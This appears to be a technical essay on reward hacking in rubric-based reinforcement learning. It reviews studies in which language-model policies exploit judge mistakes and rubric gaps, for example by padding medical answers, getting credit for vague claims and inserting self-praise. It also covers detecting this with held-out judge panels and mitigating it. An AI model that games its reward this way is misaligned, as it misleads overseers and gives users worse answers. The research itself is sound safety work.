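Developers can verify only parts of some tasks. A program can confirm that a story has 500 words and mentions a lighthouse, but not that it is worth reading. A program can also count how often the word "galactic" appears, but developers would know to check for this only after noticing that the policy overuses the word.

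DeepSeek says that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. Where it had no reliable signal, it used human-annotated supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Even so, R1 seems to have gained a lot from the stage that included its reward models. In that stage, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks of answers to open-ended requests, while its accuracy on AIME rose by less than two points.

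It is hard to say how much of that gain is real, because a version of GPT-4 judges both benchmarks and DeepSeek also used a language model to compare responses when it made the preference data for its helpfulness reward model. Those comparisons used ArenaHard's prompt format. DeepSeek kept preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths, which should have reduced one likely source of shared error. But if the two language models shared other biases, R1 could have learned to write responses that fit them, and both benchmarks would have scored this as an improvement.

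## Held-out judges for rewards based on written rubrics

No program can check whether an answer to a medical question is good, but a doctor can list what it ought to mention. Many developers now train on such lists. They write a rubric for each prompt, or have a language model write it, and a language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is a weighted share:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

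Suppose a pregnant woman asks why she has become anaemic, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises her to see a healthcare provider | 3 | No | Yes |
| Contains a medically incorrect statement | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Response B gets the higher reward despite its false statement, because the advice earns 3 points and the mistake costs only 2.

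A policy could exploit this reward through errors in the judge or omissions in the rubric. The judge might wrongly accept the vaguer claim that blood volume rises in pregnancy as meeting the first criterion. The policy could also triple the length of its answers without losing reward, because no criterion mentions length, and even a perfectly accurate judge would not prevent this.

The held-out test also has to change, because the judge is usually an existing general model and there are no preferences to split in half. Developers keep a second judge out of training, usually a stronger one from another company, and use it to score the policy's responses. The second judge may make different mistakes because another company trained it, rather than because it learned from other raters' choices. If both judges use the same rubric, any gaps in the rubric affect both.

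### Checking one judge against three

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The held-out judges were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

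Every 25 steps, the researchers had the training judge and the panel mark responses to 300 test prompts per field. They then identified the criteria that the training judge credited at that checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. For example, if the new credits weigh 50 in total and all three members reject credits weighing 20, the rate is 40%.

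| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Larger policies also had this problem with the weak judge. In medicine, models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because a single panel member can clear a criterion. But the rate could also rise without any new exploit, because responses vary between checkpoints and some criteria gain credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, these credits make up more of the total.

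The scores themselves are therefore better evidence of over-optimisation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, followed a similar pattern. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

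### Mistakes that weak and strong judges have in common

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 credits the panel unanimously rejected. In 36% of cases, the training judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the response met only some of the parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related claim, or a mere mention of the topic, instead of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

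Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that checking rubrics has fundamental limits that aren't specific to any model. This is plausible, but categories this broad would probably describe anyone's careless marking, and two judges can make the same kinds of mistakes on different responses. The analysis also excludes every mistake that at least one panel member shared, which are the mistakes a held-out judge would miss.

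The panel can also make mistakes. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. Panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100. The weak training judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, but the strong one scored 80 in both, within the panel's range. The panel rejects a fifth of the strong judge's new credits, and some of those rejections may therefore be wrong. The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel judges answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

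### A measure that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable those responses are under the policy with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

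gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see the rubric.

The measure depends on whether the policy can already satisfy the rubric when it can read the criteria. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model at 0.75 when the model had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. The model's responses with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they were a stable target.

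Within each run, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The timing of their peaks is more informative, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate well. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of the run, even in the weak-judge runs where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

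A developer could use this gap to decide when to stop training, though the stopping point made little difference in these runs. With the weak medical judge and three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap also measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric. If the rubric encourages padding, the responses written with the rubric in view will contain padding, and imitating them will register as progress.

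### When the rubric leaves something out

In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with those of the model it had started from, on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without them. Their average ratings without the rubrics show where the trained policy had become worse.

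| Quality (1 to 7) | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on facts, disclaimers or formatting that an answer should include, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, that is a gain of about 13.4 points and a loss of 0.2, so the decline in accuracy and focus hardly affected the reward.

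A stronger training judge reduced the decline in quality but did not prevent it. Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science.

However, the judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medicine, but it favours the starting model's shorter answers. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers, so the 78.4% measures model opinions rather than human preference.

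The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoidance. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, yet the judges without rubrics preferred the starting model in 57% of the 718 comparisons where both methods gave a clear winner. An outside benchmark can therefore have the same gap as the training rubrics, even if physicians wrote it. Developers should run the held-out judge twice, once with the rubric to look for the training judge's mistakes and once without it to look for gaps in the rubric.

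After a gap in a rubric is found, someone still has to change the criteria. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to do this before training. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. Another model revises the rubric until the response loses points. On nine sets of preference pairs, the revised rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. A language model decides what counts as a defect, so any gap it also overlooks would remain. Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues tested in counselling, instead adds penalties during training, after the policy has developed a bad habit.

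### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used a single held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tried to slow the exploitation it revealed. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both models scored the policy's answers to questions from a benchmark not used in training. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

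The researchers look at whether the two scores diverge, which a constant bias would not cause. If Claude always marked 10 points too low, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the other rose. A bias that depends on style could still produce a divergence, for instance if Claude gave lower scores to a format that the policy used more and more. The decline looks real in science, at least, because by late in training every answer reached the length limit.

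Rubric Dropout, the proposed remedy, leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock opening that satisfies "well organised" then earns nothing on the many steps that omit that criterion. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
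|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. Training on the full rubric and keeping the checkpoint with the best held-out score would work better than training with dropout for 600 steps. Dropout is more useful when developers can't check the held-out score often enough to find its peak. The evidence is limited to one run per setting, and a 50% dropout rate made no difference to the late average for the smallest medical policy.

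Rubrics often contain criteria that reward the same thing, which makes random dropping less effective. If two criteria both reward a summary and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped on only 25% of steps. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, and it raised Claude's scores further at every model size. Neither version can make up for a missing criterion, such as one for length, because random dropping doesn't change the balance between the criteria when averaged over many steps.

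### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins, which makes it hard to tell whether a detection method works. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the bias themselves. In their setup, called CHERRL, one judge scores the response against the rubric and another looks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise:

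reward = rubric score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The average reward minus the average rubric score measures how much the policy has exploited the bonus. If 60% of responses praise themselves, the difference is 0.3. The rubric score acts as an ideal held-out judge for this one bias, although it may contain other biases that nobody planted.

The researchers planted four features, one at a time, in an instruction-following task and a health task: self-praise, particular words, blessings and a fixed format. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Each task had only three exploited runs, so this pattern is only suggestive.

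Wang and colleagues then tested whether language-model agents could tell from the training logs when exploitation began, without seeing the rubric score or the bonus. Their own agent was off by an average of 20 steps. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70, and monitors that read samples of the policy's reasoning at fixed intervals missed three of the six cases. The main comparison includes only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agents would raise false alarms.

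CHERRL can also show when an outside judge has the same bias as the reward. Training on instruction following with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. A policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3 on IFBench but only 8.5 on Arena-Hard, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the self-praising policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge prefers some of the habits that exploitation produces, though the two-point difference between the policies could also be due to chance.

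### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel of three models from three companies sounds like three opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. On 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three are therefore equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Errors correlated about as much between frontier models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

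*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar dependence among nine somewhat older models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and at that level of correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so panels may do better on clearer questions.

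These results weaken the unanimity rule in the exploitation rate. A second and third rejection add less evidence than they seem to, and a criterion that all the judges wrongly accept never counts as exploited. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open models, so a frontier panel is probably a good check on a small open training judge and a weaker one on a training judge as capable as the panel's members. The low exploitation rate of GPT-OSS-120B could partly reflect mistakes it shares with the panel, although its closer agreement with human experts suggests it is also a better judge than GPT-4o-mini.

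Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

### Choosing between a panel and a held-out reward model

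| | Held-out reward model | Panel of language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Learns from different comparisons, but often has the same raters and base model as the training reward model | Comes from different companies, but its members' errors correlate and they may use the same rubric as the training judge |
| Cost | Needs thousands of human comparisons and a training run, then costs little per response | Needs no new comparisons, but every response costs money |
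| Closeness to human preference | Predicts the choices of a particular group of people, including their mistakes | Follows written instructions and the models' own tastes |

A panel is affordable if developers use it only for evaluation. Yang, Guo and colleagues list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $0.15 and $0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. Suppose marking a response takes 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Marking 2,000 responses at each of 600 training steps would cost about $25,000 with Claude and $1,100 with GPT-4o-mini. Using Claude only to check 1,000 responses at each of 30 checkpoints would cost $630, which is cheap compared with collecting thousands of psychologists' judgements for a reward model.

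But those judgements contain information that the panel lacks. A reward model trained on psychologists' choices can learn what they value in a reply even if nobody has written it down, whereas a panel can only apply its instructions and whatever it learned about counselling elsewhere. However, the panel was not trained on the raters' mistakes. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, liked invented web links, which a judge that could open links would reject.

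A small number of human labels would make a panel much more informative. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate each judge is and which errors the judges share. To test a policy, those examples should include responses from late in training, when exploits are most common. People should label some criteria that the training judge and the panel both credit, because the exploitation rate counts all of these as correct. They should also compare some whole answers without seeing the rubric, since they may value something that neither the rubric nor the judges' grading covers.
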